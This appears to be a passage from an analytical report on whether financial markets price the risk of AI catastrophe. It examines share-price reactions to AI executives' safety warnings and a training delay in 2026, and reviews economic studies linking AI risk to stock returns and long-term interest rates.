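Researchers estimate both numbers by fitting a straight line to the share's daily returns and the market's over an earlier period, often 120 to 250 trading days. The period usually ends a week or more before the news, in case it leaked. The share's daily returns differ from the line because of factors other than the market's movements. An abnormal return no larger than the typical difference could easily be chance.

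Nvidia's shares closed down 3.3% on Monday 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite fell 0.56%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). If α was zero and β was 2, Nvidia's expected return was 2 × −0.56%, or −1.12%, and its abnormal return was −3.3% minus −1.12%, or about −2.2%. These values of α and β are plausible for a volatile chip company but aren't estimated from Nvidia's trading record.

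A different β wouldn't change the result much, because the market barely moved. The abnormal return would be −2.7% with a β of 1 and −1.6% with a β of 3. Nvidia's ordinary volatility matters more. If its daily abnormal return is typically 2% in either direction (another assumption), one of at least 2.2% would occur on more than a quarter of days. Nvidia's fall is therefore weak evidence by itself. The fall across many chipmakers is stronger evidence, but not as strong as their number suggests, because their shares tend to move together anyway.

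Measuring share prices over a longer period after the news would give slow investors time to react, but more unrelated events would also affect prices. The Nasdaq was 9% lower on 7 December than on 14 September. Between those dates, Nvidia's board removed Huang and brought him back, the Democrats won Congress, and Anthropic went public.

The method also subtracts the news's effect on the market as a whole. If Amodei had convinced investors that everyone might die, all shares might have fallen by 5%, and a company with a β of 1 would have had an abnormal return of zero. An event study can therefore show which companies lost more than others, but it is poor at detecting a fear that affects all companies equally. The S&P 500 fell by only 0.48% on 14 September, so any such fear probably had little effect on prices, unless good news offset it.

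### The September sell-off

Selling began in Asia. The South Korean memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Samsung Electronics closed down more than 6% and 4% respectively, and the Japanese investment company SoftBank fell 10%, according to *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (Sunil, 2026), which cites CNBC. The News International put SoftBank's fall at 13%. In Europe, ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, was soon down more than 5%. Siemens Energy and Schneider Electric, which sell electrical equipment to data centers, also fell. In New York, Micron fell about 7% during the day and closed about 5% lower.

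Some of the biggest AI companies gained. In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, Roytburg (2026) reported that Google's parent Alphabet was up almost 2% that morning, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while an index of semiconductor companies was down almost 6%. The gap lasted until the close, when communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, was up 2.79% and the technology sector was down 1.67%.

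Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt the companies that sell data center equipment far more than the ones that buy it. If AI stopped improving so fast, he predicted, the buyers would "just all stop building data centers and just digest what they have". Their revenue could keep growing while their spending fell. He compared them to Amazon, which built fewer warehouses after the pandemic and had much more cash as a result, because it kept using the ones it had.

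That explanation fits the pattern better than a fear of extinction does. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, and its shareholders would die in a catastrophe along with Nvidia's, yet Alphabet's shares rose. The comparison isn't perfect, because investors who believed that Amodei, Altman and Musk would slow down might lower their estimate of the danger, even after reading an alarming essay about it.

A few of the price changes fit Luria's account less well. TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, fell only 1.2%. Amazon was down about 1.6% that morning, although it spends as heavily on data centers as the companies that gained. Luria also doubted that a slowdown was happening, since no laboratory had announced a halt to training. Another analyst, Dan Ives, expected software companies, Meta and other developers to use any pause by OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up. If investors agreed with him, Meta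 rose because its rivals might slow down, not because of its own spending.

Oil and interest rates also gave investors reasons to sell. Brent crude rose after Saudi Arabia shut down a pipeline, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%, and traders put an 88% probability on an interest rate rise that Wednesday. This news can explain why the market fell. It explains less well why chipmakers lost several percent while Alphabet gained, although rising rates hurt some companies more than others.

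The size of Nvidia's fall gives a rough idea of how seriously investors took the call. If a real industry-wide slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by 30%, an abnormal return of −2.2% would mean that investors had raised their estimate of the chance of a slowdown by about seven percentage points. They had reasons not to raise it further. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and later called the danger a hoax.

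### OpenAI's postponed IPO

None of this measures whether investors penalized the people who issued the warning. Anthropic and OpenAI had no public share price in September. Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, had one, but investors value it for rockets and satellites as well as AI.

SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors, so its stock was the closest thing to a listed OpenAI share, and it fell much further than Nvidia's. SoftBank is therefore a reasonable place to start looking for evidence that Altman's warning cost his shareholders money.

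That weekend, however, Altman also confirmed that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026, as The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported on 13 September. The company moved the listing to 2027. An IPO would have made it much easier for SoftBank to sell some of its OpenAI shares or borrow against them, so the delay alone could have caused a large fall in SoftBank's share price.

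If OpenAI shares made up half of SoftBank's value, a 10% fall in SoftBank would imply that investors had cut their estimate of OpenAI's value by a fifth. Yet two months later, private investors bought OpenAI shares at a valuation 47% higher than in March. Either investors became much more optimistic in those two months, or much of SoftBank's fall reflected the wait for an IPO and other worries about SoftBank.

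Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, and its shares rose that morning. The stake is a much smaller part of Microsoft's value than of SoftBank's, so larger gains elsewhere could have hidden a loss on it. Still, if investors had concluded that Altman's pessimism made OpenAI much less valuable, that should have had some negative effect on Microsoft's share price.

Even if the postponed IPO caused the whole fall in SoftBank's shares, the warning might be partly responsible, because Altman linked the postponement to safety. SoftBank's shareholders would then have lost money because of something he did about the danger, rather than because of his opinion of it. They might have lost nothing if he had said the same things but kept the IPO on schedule.

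### The November training delay

Anthropic had its own share price by 30 November. Amodei announced that day that the company would put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety hadn't improved enough by January. He argued that six weeks was "substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

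Anthropic's shares opened roughly 7% higher (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026) and closed at $106.45, up $14.57, or 15.9% (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). With about 18 billion shares, the company gained roughly $260 billion in value on the day its chief executive announced the delay.

An event study of this day runs into trouble immediately. Anthropic had traded for only six sessions, which give five returns from one close to the next. The uncertainty of an estimated β, its standard error, is roughly

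standard error of β ≈ daily misses / (market's daily moves × √(n − 1))

where n is the number of returns. Suppose Anthropic's shares typically miss the line by 8% a day and the market typically moves by 1.5%. With five returns, the standard error is 8 / (1.5 × 2), or about 2.7, so a true β of 2 could easily come out as 0 or 5. With 250 returns it would be about 0.3.

The uncertainty about β doesn't matter much here. The Nasdaq rose 1.45% that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026), so even a β of 5 would account for only about 7 percentage points of Anthropic's 15.86% rise. The shares clearly did much better than the market, but the reason is harder to establish.

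Large moves had been common since the IPO. The shares fell more than 10% on their second day (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*) and within a few days traded below the $83 offer price (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). On Friday 27 November, the last session before the announcement, they rose 10.98%. Unless the plan had leaked, the training delay can't explain Friday's gain, and whatever caused that gain may still have been affecting the price on Monday.

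Rumors had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption. Nolan reported that the company hadn't confirmed them and that some experts thought they were overblown. An investor who believed them might have concluded that Anthropic's technology was further ahead than anyone had realized, and that governments and banks would soon pay for protection.

More than half of the day's gain came after the market opened, although investors could already read Amodei's announcement by then. The shares opened at about $98 and rose another 8% by the close. Prices of heavily traded shares usually adjust to simple news within minutes. The adjustment may have taken longer in this case because his essay ran to more than 4,000 words, but other news, or enthusiasm for a rebounding share, could also explain much of the later rise.

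A six-week delay shouldn't have moved the price much in either direction. If it pushed back all of Anthropic's profits by six weeks, and investors discount future profits at 10% a year, the company would lose about 1.1% of its value, or roughly $1 a share. That loss couldn't be distinguished from the share's ordinary daily moves of $8 or $10. The loss could be greater if customers left for a rival with a newer model.

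Shareholders may have welcomed the announcement. They might have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be extremely capable, or expected it to prevent an expensive accident. Some may have expected a longer pause and been relieved that it was only six weeks. The closing price fits all of these explanations equally well, but it makes a very large penalty for the delay unlikely. If the delay had cut Anthropic's value by a fifth, the rest of the day's news would have had to raise the shares by about 45% to produce the actual gain.

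In his essay, Amodei proposed that the government block the training or release of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. He also proposed that every developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day version of this wait, and it was moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security.

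His November essay proposed industry-wide limits in more detail than his September one, but chipmakers' shares rose on 30 November. If the September essay had frightened Nvidia's investors, they had at least as much reason to worry about the November one.

### The December post

Late on Sunday 6 December, Amodei wrote on X that the US industry shouldn't pause AI development on its own but should join a global pause that included China. He called the chance that China would agree "very low" but added that "we should try", according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He thought a global slowdown was more realistic, with democracies tightening security and restricting exports to China, and China's government limiting AI to protect its own power.

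Anthropic's shares were down about 3% before regular trading began on Monday, the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported in *หุ้น Anthropic ร่วง 3% ก่อนเปิดตลาด*. They closed more than 8% lower, ending a run of seven daily gains, according to 卢 (2026) in *美股科技股重挫！特斯拉市值一夜蒸发1.1万亿元*. The Nasdaq fell 1.49%.

In the post, Amodei ruled out a pause by US companies alone, which should have reassured any shareholder who feared that he would sacrifice Anthropic's lead for safety. Shareholders who feared a global halt had only slight cause for worry, because he thought one very unlikely. He had written a week earlier that pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", so his support for a global pause was a modest change, and it seems too small to have taken 8% off the price.

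Investors also had good reasons to sell that were unrelated to the post. The shares had gained 37% in the previous week's five sessions. البيان's *«أنثروبيك» تهبط بأكثر من 7% مع اتساع الضغوط على أسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reported that existing shareholders could sell about 303 million more shares, worth around $34 billion, from 15 December. Investors who expected those sales had a reason to sell first. On the same Sunday evening, Reuters reported that the US National Security Agency was considering limits on the use of AI in cryptography, the field in which Anthropic had just published results.

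AI shares generally fell on Monday. Nvidia fell 5.7% after it delayed its quarterly report, and Tesla fell 10.4% after it ended merger talks with SpaceX, according to KTBB's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag Wall Street lower as Tesla tumbles* (2026), an Associated Press story. Micron fell 6.7% after the research firm Bernstein downgraded it, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Nvidia, Tesla sell-off deepens* (2026). Nebius, which rents out computing for AI, fell more than 7%.

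Reuters' *Anthropic's Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) had described Anthropic's listing as a proxy for the whole AI trade. If investors treat the shares that way, other AI companies are a better comparison than the Nasdaq. On 7 December, Anthropic's shares did about two or three percentage points worse than Nvidia's and roughly the same as Nebius's, although neither company's leaders had called for a pause.

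The table gives the abnormal returns for three of the moves, measured against the Nasdaq, with α set to zero and β set to each of three assumed values.

| Share and day | Actual return | Nasdaq | Abnormal return, β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 14 September | −3.3% | −0.56% | −2.7% | −2.2% | −1.6% |
| Anthropic, 30 November | +15.9% | +1.45% | +14.4% | +13.0% | +11.5% |
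| Anthropic, 7 December | about −8% | −1.49% | −6.5% | −5.0% | −3.5% |

Anthropic's abnormal returns are larger than Nvidia's, but they are probably worse evidence about the effect of Amodei's messages, because 5% moves were routine for Anthropic in its first weeks of trading.

Price movements in the hours just after the post would be more informative than the full day's change. US exchanges began 23-hour trading that Sunday night, so a researcher with minute-by-minute prices could check whether Anthropic's shares dropped as soon as the post appeared, and whether Nvidia's dropped with them. But the report about the National Security Agency came out the same evening, so even this test would depend on knowing exactly when investors saw each piece of news.

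### When essays did move prices in February

Investors generally pay attention to essays about AI. A 7,000-word memo that went viral in February 2026 described a hypothetical future in which companies rush to replace workers with AI tools that quickly become cheap commodities. Shares of several companies it mentioned, including DoorDash, American Express, Uber and Mastercard, fell by 4% or more, according to Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk*. IBM's shares fell 13% the same week, after Anthropic announced a product for working with old software code, a business IBM partly depends on.

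Investors could see from both pieces of news how particular companies might lose money. A DoorDash shareholder could follow the memo's reasoning from layoffs to fewer restaurant deliveries, then sell DoorDash and buy something safer. Investors can't work out from a 25% chance that things go really, really badly which shares to sell or what would be safer. Like the memo, the essay of 12 September gave investors a reason to sell particular shares, because it implied fewer orders for chipmakers such as Micron.

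Investor Paul Kedrosky suggested another reason an outsider's memo had so much influence. He told Axios that banks wanted to stay on good terms with AI companies to win work on their IPOs. Bank analysts therefore said little about their doubts, and investors looked elsewhere for skeptical views.

The memo may have moved prices just by drawing attention to the companies it named. Comparing each of them with a similar company that the memo left out could test this. If investors had become worried about card payments, a card company that the memo didn't mention should have fallen about as much as Mastercard. If only the named companies fell, and recovered within a few days, the cause was more likely publicity. Amodei's statements also get a great deal of publicity, so a brief fall after one of them wouldn't show that investors had lowered their estimate of Anthropic's future profits.

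### Whether one explanation fits

The cases suggest that investors worry more about limits on the whole industry's spending than about a leader's warnings or one company's delay. When three rival chief executives agreed on a slowdown in September, shares in companies that sell chips and equipment fell, while shares in several of their customers rose. Anthropic's shares rose in November when it delayed one of its models. In February, investors sold shares in companies whose earnings seemed at risk, but did not obviously react to the wider question of human survival.

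The explanation fits September best and doesn't account for the rise in chipmakers' shares on 30 November, when Amodei asked the government for binding limits on everyone. Its defenders could reply that investors already knew his views by then, so a second essay told them little, and that Altman and Musk had made the September call surprising by endorsing it within hours. Those points are fair, but they are easier to think of once the prices are known.

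Chipmakers and their customers also moved in opposite directions on 7 December, when Nvidia, Micron and AMD fell and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet rose. Most of the reasons journalists gave were specific to one company, such as Nvidia's late report and the launch of Meta's Muse agent in Europe. Perhaps investors move money from chipmakers to their customers whenever they begin to doubt that spending on data centers will last, and a call for a slowdown is just one possible cause of that doubt. If so, the September pattern is weaker evidence about the effect of Amodei's essay than it first appears.

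A binding limit would test the explanation much better than another essay would. If Congress or a large state moved unexpectedly close to passing a waiting period like the one Amodei proposed, chipmakers' shares should fall relative to the market that day, and shares of companies that buy chips should fall less or rise. If chipmakers' shares didn't react, that would be strong evidence against the explanation. Researchers would need a separate measure of how likely investors thought the law was, for example from a prediction market. Without one, defenders could excuse any lack of reaction by saying nobody had expected the law to pass.

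The claim that investors ignore one company's delay may be tested sooner, in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether to extend the pause in training. By then its shares will have traded for about thirty sessions, enough for a rough estimate of β, and their price may be less volatile. If Anthropic alone announced a longer delay, and its shares fell by several percent while those of Alphabet and Nvidia held steady, that would show that investors do mark down a company's shares for its own caution.

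A fall in share price after a statement alone would be harder to reconcile with the explanation. If Amodei raised his estimate of the chance of disaster from 25% to 40% in an interview, and Anthropic's shares then stayed down for weeks relative to other AI companies' with no other news to explain it, that would be the closest thing yet to evidence that investors penalize a company for its leader's pessimism.

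## Whether market prices contain AI risk at all

If investors put no price on the danger of advanced AI, a chief executive can't change a company's value by talking about it, except through side effects on sales, staff or politics. Economists have looked for such a price in shares and government bonds. Share prices are better for detecting risks that hurt some companies more than others. Extinction would hurt every company, so the risk of it leaves most relative share prices unchanged, and economists have looked at interest rates instead to learn what investors think about it.

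### AI risk in the news

In this research, investors "price" a risk if they demand higher average returns from shares that are more exposed to it. Suppose they expect two companies' shares to be worth $110 each in a year, but one company's results depend heavily on AI policy. They might pay $100 for the safer share and $98 for the riskier one. The lower price compensates them for the risk by raising the riskier share's average return to about 12%, compared with 10% for the safer one.

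Investors could also subtract the expected loss from a company's value and demand no extra return for bearing the risk. A test for a risk premium would then find none, even though the risk had lowered the price.

In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Yanhui Shen (2026) searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained both an AI term and a word such as "danger" or "crisis". Software grouped the articles' vocabulary into 18 recurring topics. Shen dropped four that had little to do with AI risk and compared the other 14 with the seven categories of harm in MIT's AI Risk Repository. Only four categories matched any topic: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm.

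For each of the four, Shen calculated how much more news appeared each day than expected from recent days. Shen then estimated how strongly every US-listed share had moved with those surprises over the previous three months, sorted the shares into five groups by this estimate, and compared the groups' returns in the following month.

Only the misinformation category was reliably priced. After adjusting for standard influences on returns, such as company size, shares that tended to rise most with misinformation news beat those at the other end by 0.49–0.57% a month, or roughly 6–7% a year. The result also held in all 30 versions of a second test.

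"Misinformation" is a misleading name for what Shen measured. The whole category came from part of a single topic covering elections, government policy and AI regulation. Its peaks mostly coincided with policy news, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, a White House executive order and technology companies' voluntary safety commitments. In Shen's interpretation, such news makes AI policy clearer, and investors want compensation for holding shares that do badly when policy is unclear.

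The premium may also be less reliable than the alphas suggest. Before the adjustments, the gap in returns between the top and bottom groups was 0.43% a month, which could easily be chance. Shen sorted the groups by exposure, but in the month after sorting, the difference in exposure between the top and bottom groups was about a twentieth of what it had been. Investors would have struggled to demand compensation for an exposure that faded so quickly.

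The MIT catalog has a category for AI system safety and failures, which includes severe failures of highly capable systems. None of Shen's topics matched it closely enough to produce a measure, so the study did not test whether investors price that risk. The *Journal* had covered the subject, and one article Shen counted as relevant was about a "godfather of AI" who feared human extinction. But the software groups words that often appear together, so it can merge a fairly small number of articles about extinction into larger topics such as politics.

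### Everyday failures and regulation

*The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) examines the stock returns of US companies outside the technology industry around OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It ranks the companies by their existing ESG scores, which rate how well a company handles environmental, social and governance problems. From the day before the release to ten trading days after it, the lowest-rated fifth had an average abnormal return of −2.9%, and the highest-rated fifth had +1.0%.

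The effect was stronger among companies more exposed to AI and came mainly from the social part of the score, especially privacy and data security. Options that pay out if a share price collapses also became relatively more expensive for companies with poor social scores, but analysts didn't revise their earnings forecasts differently for these companies than for those with better scores. Ceccarelli and Wang concluded that investors had begun to demand more compensation for bearing a small chance of a costly AI failure, such as a data breach or a discrimination lawsuit, but hadn't lowered their profit forecasts.

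The timing is a problem for this conclusion. On the day ChatGPT came out, the chair of the Federal Reserve signaled that interest rates would rise more slowly, and US shares jumped about 3%. Companies with low and high scores may have reacted differently to that news. Studying thousands of companies doesn't solve the problem, because they all went through the same two weeks.

Ceccarelli and Wang therefore looked at a second event, OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, and found that low-rated companies again did worse. They treated the dismissal as news about AI safety, although the law firm that later reviewed it blamed a breakdown in trust. They also found that, among companies highly exposed to AI, buying the low-rated shares and betting against the high-rated ones would have earned about 55% over 2023 and 2024. That seems far too much to compensate for the risk of data breaches,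 so some of it probably came from luck or the AI boom.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, Kris Shen (2025), who is not the other Shen cited in this report, measured how much managers and analysts talked about AI on companies' earnings calls. When companies were weighted by size, stocks in the tenth that discussed AI most returned 0.67–0.99% a month more than those in the tenth that discussed it least, after standard adjustments, between 2009 and 2024. When companies were weighted equally, the gap reversed. Kris Shen argues that investors want higher returns for owning large, established users of AI because regulators are most likely to target them, and that investors accept lower returns from smaller companies new to AI because those mainly offer opportunity.

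The most direct evidence comes from the ten trading days after President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, when the fifth of companies most exposed to AI did 1.84 percentage points worse than the least exposed fifth. The most exposed fifth had done 1.49 points better after ChatGPT's release. The monthly premium is harder to interpret, because high returns during an AI boom may have been unexpected gains rather than returns investors had required in advance. Estimates of expected returns from option prices, which don't rely on hindsight, gave a smaller premium of 0.45–0.73% a month. Another method, meant to account for omitted factors, mostly showed no significant premium.

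Investors seem to care about AI policy, which supports one step in the argument that they reward optimism. But the executive order applied to developers regardless of what their leaders said about catastrophe. Neither study tested whether investors fear a disaster on the scale Amodei describes, and Ceccarelli and Wang left out the technology companies most likely to cause one.

### The interest-rate argument

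People save because they expect to be alive later and to want the money then. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that advanced AI could undermine either expectation. A worker who expects AI to make her ten times richer within a decade has little reason to save now and may prefer to borrow. She also has little reason to save if she expects AI to kill everyone. When many people want to borrow and few want to lend, interest rates rise.

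The argument concerns the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. Economists often calculate it with a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g / σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of people's consumption, and ρ measures how much they prefer having something now rather than later. σ measures how readily they shift spending from one year to another when interest rates change. In an example from Chow and colleagues, ρ is 1% and σ is 1, so growth of 1% a year produces a real rate of 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the real rate would be 31%.

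Extinction risk raises ρ. Someone willing to lend $100 for a year in return for $102 would want about $103 if there were a 1% chance that nobody would be alive to collect. An extinction risk of 1% a year therefore adds about one percentage point to the real rate.

In a January 2023 forum post, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either AI was unlikely to transform the world for decades or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would. Three years later, the podcast episode *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026) discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations still weren't showing up in interest rates.

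Chow and colleagues thought share prices were a much worse guide, partly because faster growth would raise both companies' profits and the rate at which investors discount them.

Low real rates are strong evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth or imminent extinction, but much weaker evidence about smaller risks. If every saver accepted Evan Hubinger's estimate that the risk is about 1% a year, real rates would be about one percentage point higher. If the people who accepted it held only a tenth of all savings, the effect might be about 0.1 points, and ordinary news about inflation or government borrowing often moves long-term rates by more than that.

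Some economists also doubt that growth caused by AI would raise rates. The blog post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues acknowledge one version of this problem, which is that people still have a reason to save if growth keeps bringing new products they badly want. People may also save more if they are very unsure whether AI will make them richer or poorer.

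Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built models with opposite predictions for interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), he found that rates would rise substantially before transformative AI arrived if wealthier households were going to control more of the automated labor. In his later model, AI automates most human work and raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

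The prediction about extinction is more robust because it holds in every type of model that Chow and colleagues reviewed. But an investor may fear both extinction, which makes her save less, and losing her job to AI, which makes her save more. She could therefore be very worried about AI without changing her savings.

Well-informed traders can't easily correct a rate that is too low, either. Suppose a hedge fund is sure that AI will kill everyone in ten years, so it bets against long-term inflation-linked bonds. If the real yield on a 20-year bond that pays everything at the end rose from 2% to 3%, the bond's price would fall by about 18% and the fund would profit. But yields will rise only if many other people become worried enough to save less, and this must happen while the fund can still enjoy the profit. Long-term rates may therefore reflect what ordinary savers expect more than what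 the best-informed investors know.

### Bond yields around model releases

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI, so other economists have studied how yields change when developers release new models. They measure the changes in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. A fall in yield from 4.25% to 4.15% is 10 basis points, and it raises the price of a 20-year bond that pays everything at the end by about 2%.

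*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that yields on long-term US government bonds fall around major AI model releases. The first version covered 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released an important model. Yields fell by an average of more than 10 basis points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

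To test whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi measured yield changes around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. Looking 15 trading days either side of a release, and allowing for the number of bonds tested, they put the probability of such large changes occurring by chance at about 4%. With 30 days either side it was 13%, so the longer comparison is much less convincing.

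They also checked how each release affected forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Forecasters brought forward their expected date for general AI around the time of 17 releases and pushed it back around the time of the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the releases where forecasters brought the date forward. If investors had reasoned as Chow and colleagues describe, faster progress should have raised yields.

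Taken literally, the standard theory implies that the falls occurred because each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or an abundance so great that money no longer matters) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that yearly chance would have fallen by 2.9 points. Investors would have to have started out believing it was at least 2.9%, or about one in four over a decade, and then lost most of that belief while AI was improving faster than forecasters expected. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the model's assumptions implausible.

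A second comparison tested whether a change in the fear of extinction could fully explain the movement in yields. Ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk alone should move both prices by the same proportion and leave the ratio between them unchanged. For longer-term bonds the ratio did change, though the change was only marginally significant. Something else must have moved yields, probably lower expected inflation. The ratio can't be used to tell whether fear of extinction also changed, because any effect of that fear cancels out.

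Good news about AI could also lower yields without making anyone more pessimistic. It might make the owners of AI companies richer, and rich people save a larger share of their money. It might also make government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, calculated that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, because tax revenue would grow much more than spending. Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of insurance against a US default, which counts somewhat against the idea that yields fell because the debt became safer.

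Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the exercise with 24 releases of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, and 23 releases of open-weight models. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, long-term yields typically fell by about 10 basis points for closed models and rose by about 10 for open ones. Across all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero.

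This makes it harder to read the earlier result as evidence of investors' views on extinction. Metaculus forecasts of general AI moved by similar amounts around both kinds of release, so both seem to have brought comparable news about progress. If fear of extinction drove yields, each closed release must have lowered investors' estimate of the yearly risk by about 0.1 percentage points and each open release raised it by the same amount. That is possible, since users can strip the safeguards from an open model and the developer can't recall it. But the open models were generally less capable, and the two effects would have had to cancel almost exactly. It seems more likely that yields moved for some other reason, such as who would profit from each kind of model or how much companies would borrow to use it.

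The two studies' results also conflict. Andrews and Farboodi emphasize the difference between releases that brought Metaculus forecasts forward and those that pushed them back, but Björkegren found no meaningful difference between the two groups. Andrews and Farboodi got similar results to their original ones after adding Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open at the time. In some of Björkegren's checks, the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general upward trend in yields. With so few releases, many of them only weeks apart, the choice of models can change the results.

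These studies detect only changes in belief, so a pooled effect near zero doesn't show that investors think extinction is impossible. If investors had put the risk at 1% a year since 2022 and no release had changed their estimate, the result would be the same as if they had never worried about it.

### Three readings of a missing price

Investors may think the risk of catastrophe is negligible, they may take it seriously but have no way to hedge it by buying something that pays out if it happens, or they may never have considered it. Prices could look much the same today in all three cases, but the evidence outside prices would differ.

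| Reading | Long-term real interest rates | Reaction to a vivid warning with no new facts | Answers when researchers ask investors for odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is negligible | No increase | None | Low and stable |
| Investors can't hedge it | Higher, if enough savers are worried | Little | High, with some people saving less |
| Investors haven't considered it | No increase at first | Possibly large | Hesitant, and dependent on the wording |

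The interest-rate argument is most useful against the second reading. Investors who can't hedge extinction can still spend more and save less, which would push up real rates. If most savers feared a high chance of extinction soon, real rates should have risen noticeably. The effect of a 1% annual risk could be hard to detect, particularly if people were also saving more in case AI took their jobs.

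The effect of AI risk on share prices also depends on which danger investors want to hedge. People who fear losing income to AI can buy AI shares as insurance, as they do in Chen's model, where a 1% annual chance of a sudden leap in AI makes the price-dividend ratio of AI shares roughly double that of other shares. The insurance is incomplete because investors can't buy founders' stakes or companies that don't exist yet. No share pays out after extinction, so people who feared only that would have no reason to pay extra for AI companies. High AI share prices could therefore reflect a good deal of worry about jobs and none about survival, though optimism about profits would explain them just as well.

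The first reading is harder to distinguish from the third, because neither implies higher interest rates. When S&P's Naveen Sarma said that an AI apocalypse didn't really come up in his meetings, he could have been describing investors who had dismissed the idea or who had never thought about it. Many must at least have heard of it by then, since Amodei had been giving his odds in public for three years. The reaction to his September essay slightly favors the first reading. A call for a slowdown from three rival chief executives should have alerted anyone who hadn't considered the danger, yet the S&P 500 barely fell. The long-term real yield would be a better measure, because fear of extinction should raise it, but high oil prices and an expected interest rate rise were also affecting bonds that day.

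A survey could distinguish the three readings more cheaply than another study of prices. Researchers could ask fund managers how likely AI is to kill most people within ten years, repeat the question in different words a month later, and ask whether the managers had changed their own pension saving or mortgage plans. Managers who had judged the risk negligible should give similar low answers both times, while those who had never considered it would probably give inconsistent answers. If a manager said 10% both times and had stopped paying into a pension, that would be good evidence for the second reading.

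How long the optimism premium stays the same depends partly on why investors ignore warnings about AI risk. Those who have judged the risk negligible will probably ignore the next warning too. Those who haven't considered it might start to after a serious accident, and they could then react to statements from chief executives that they had ignored for years.
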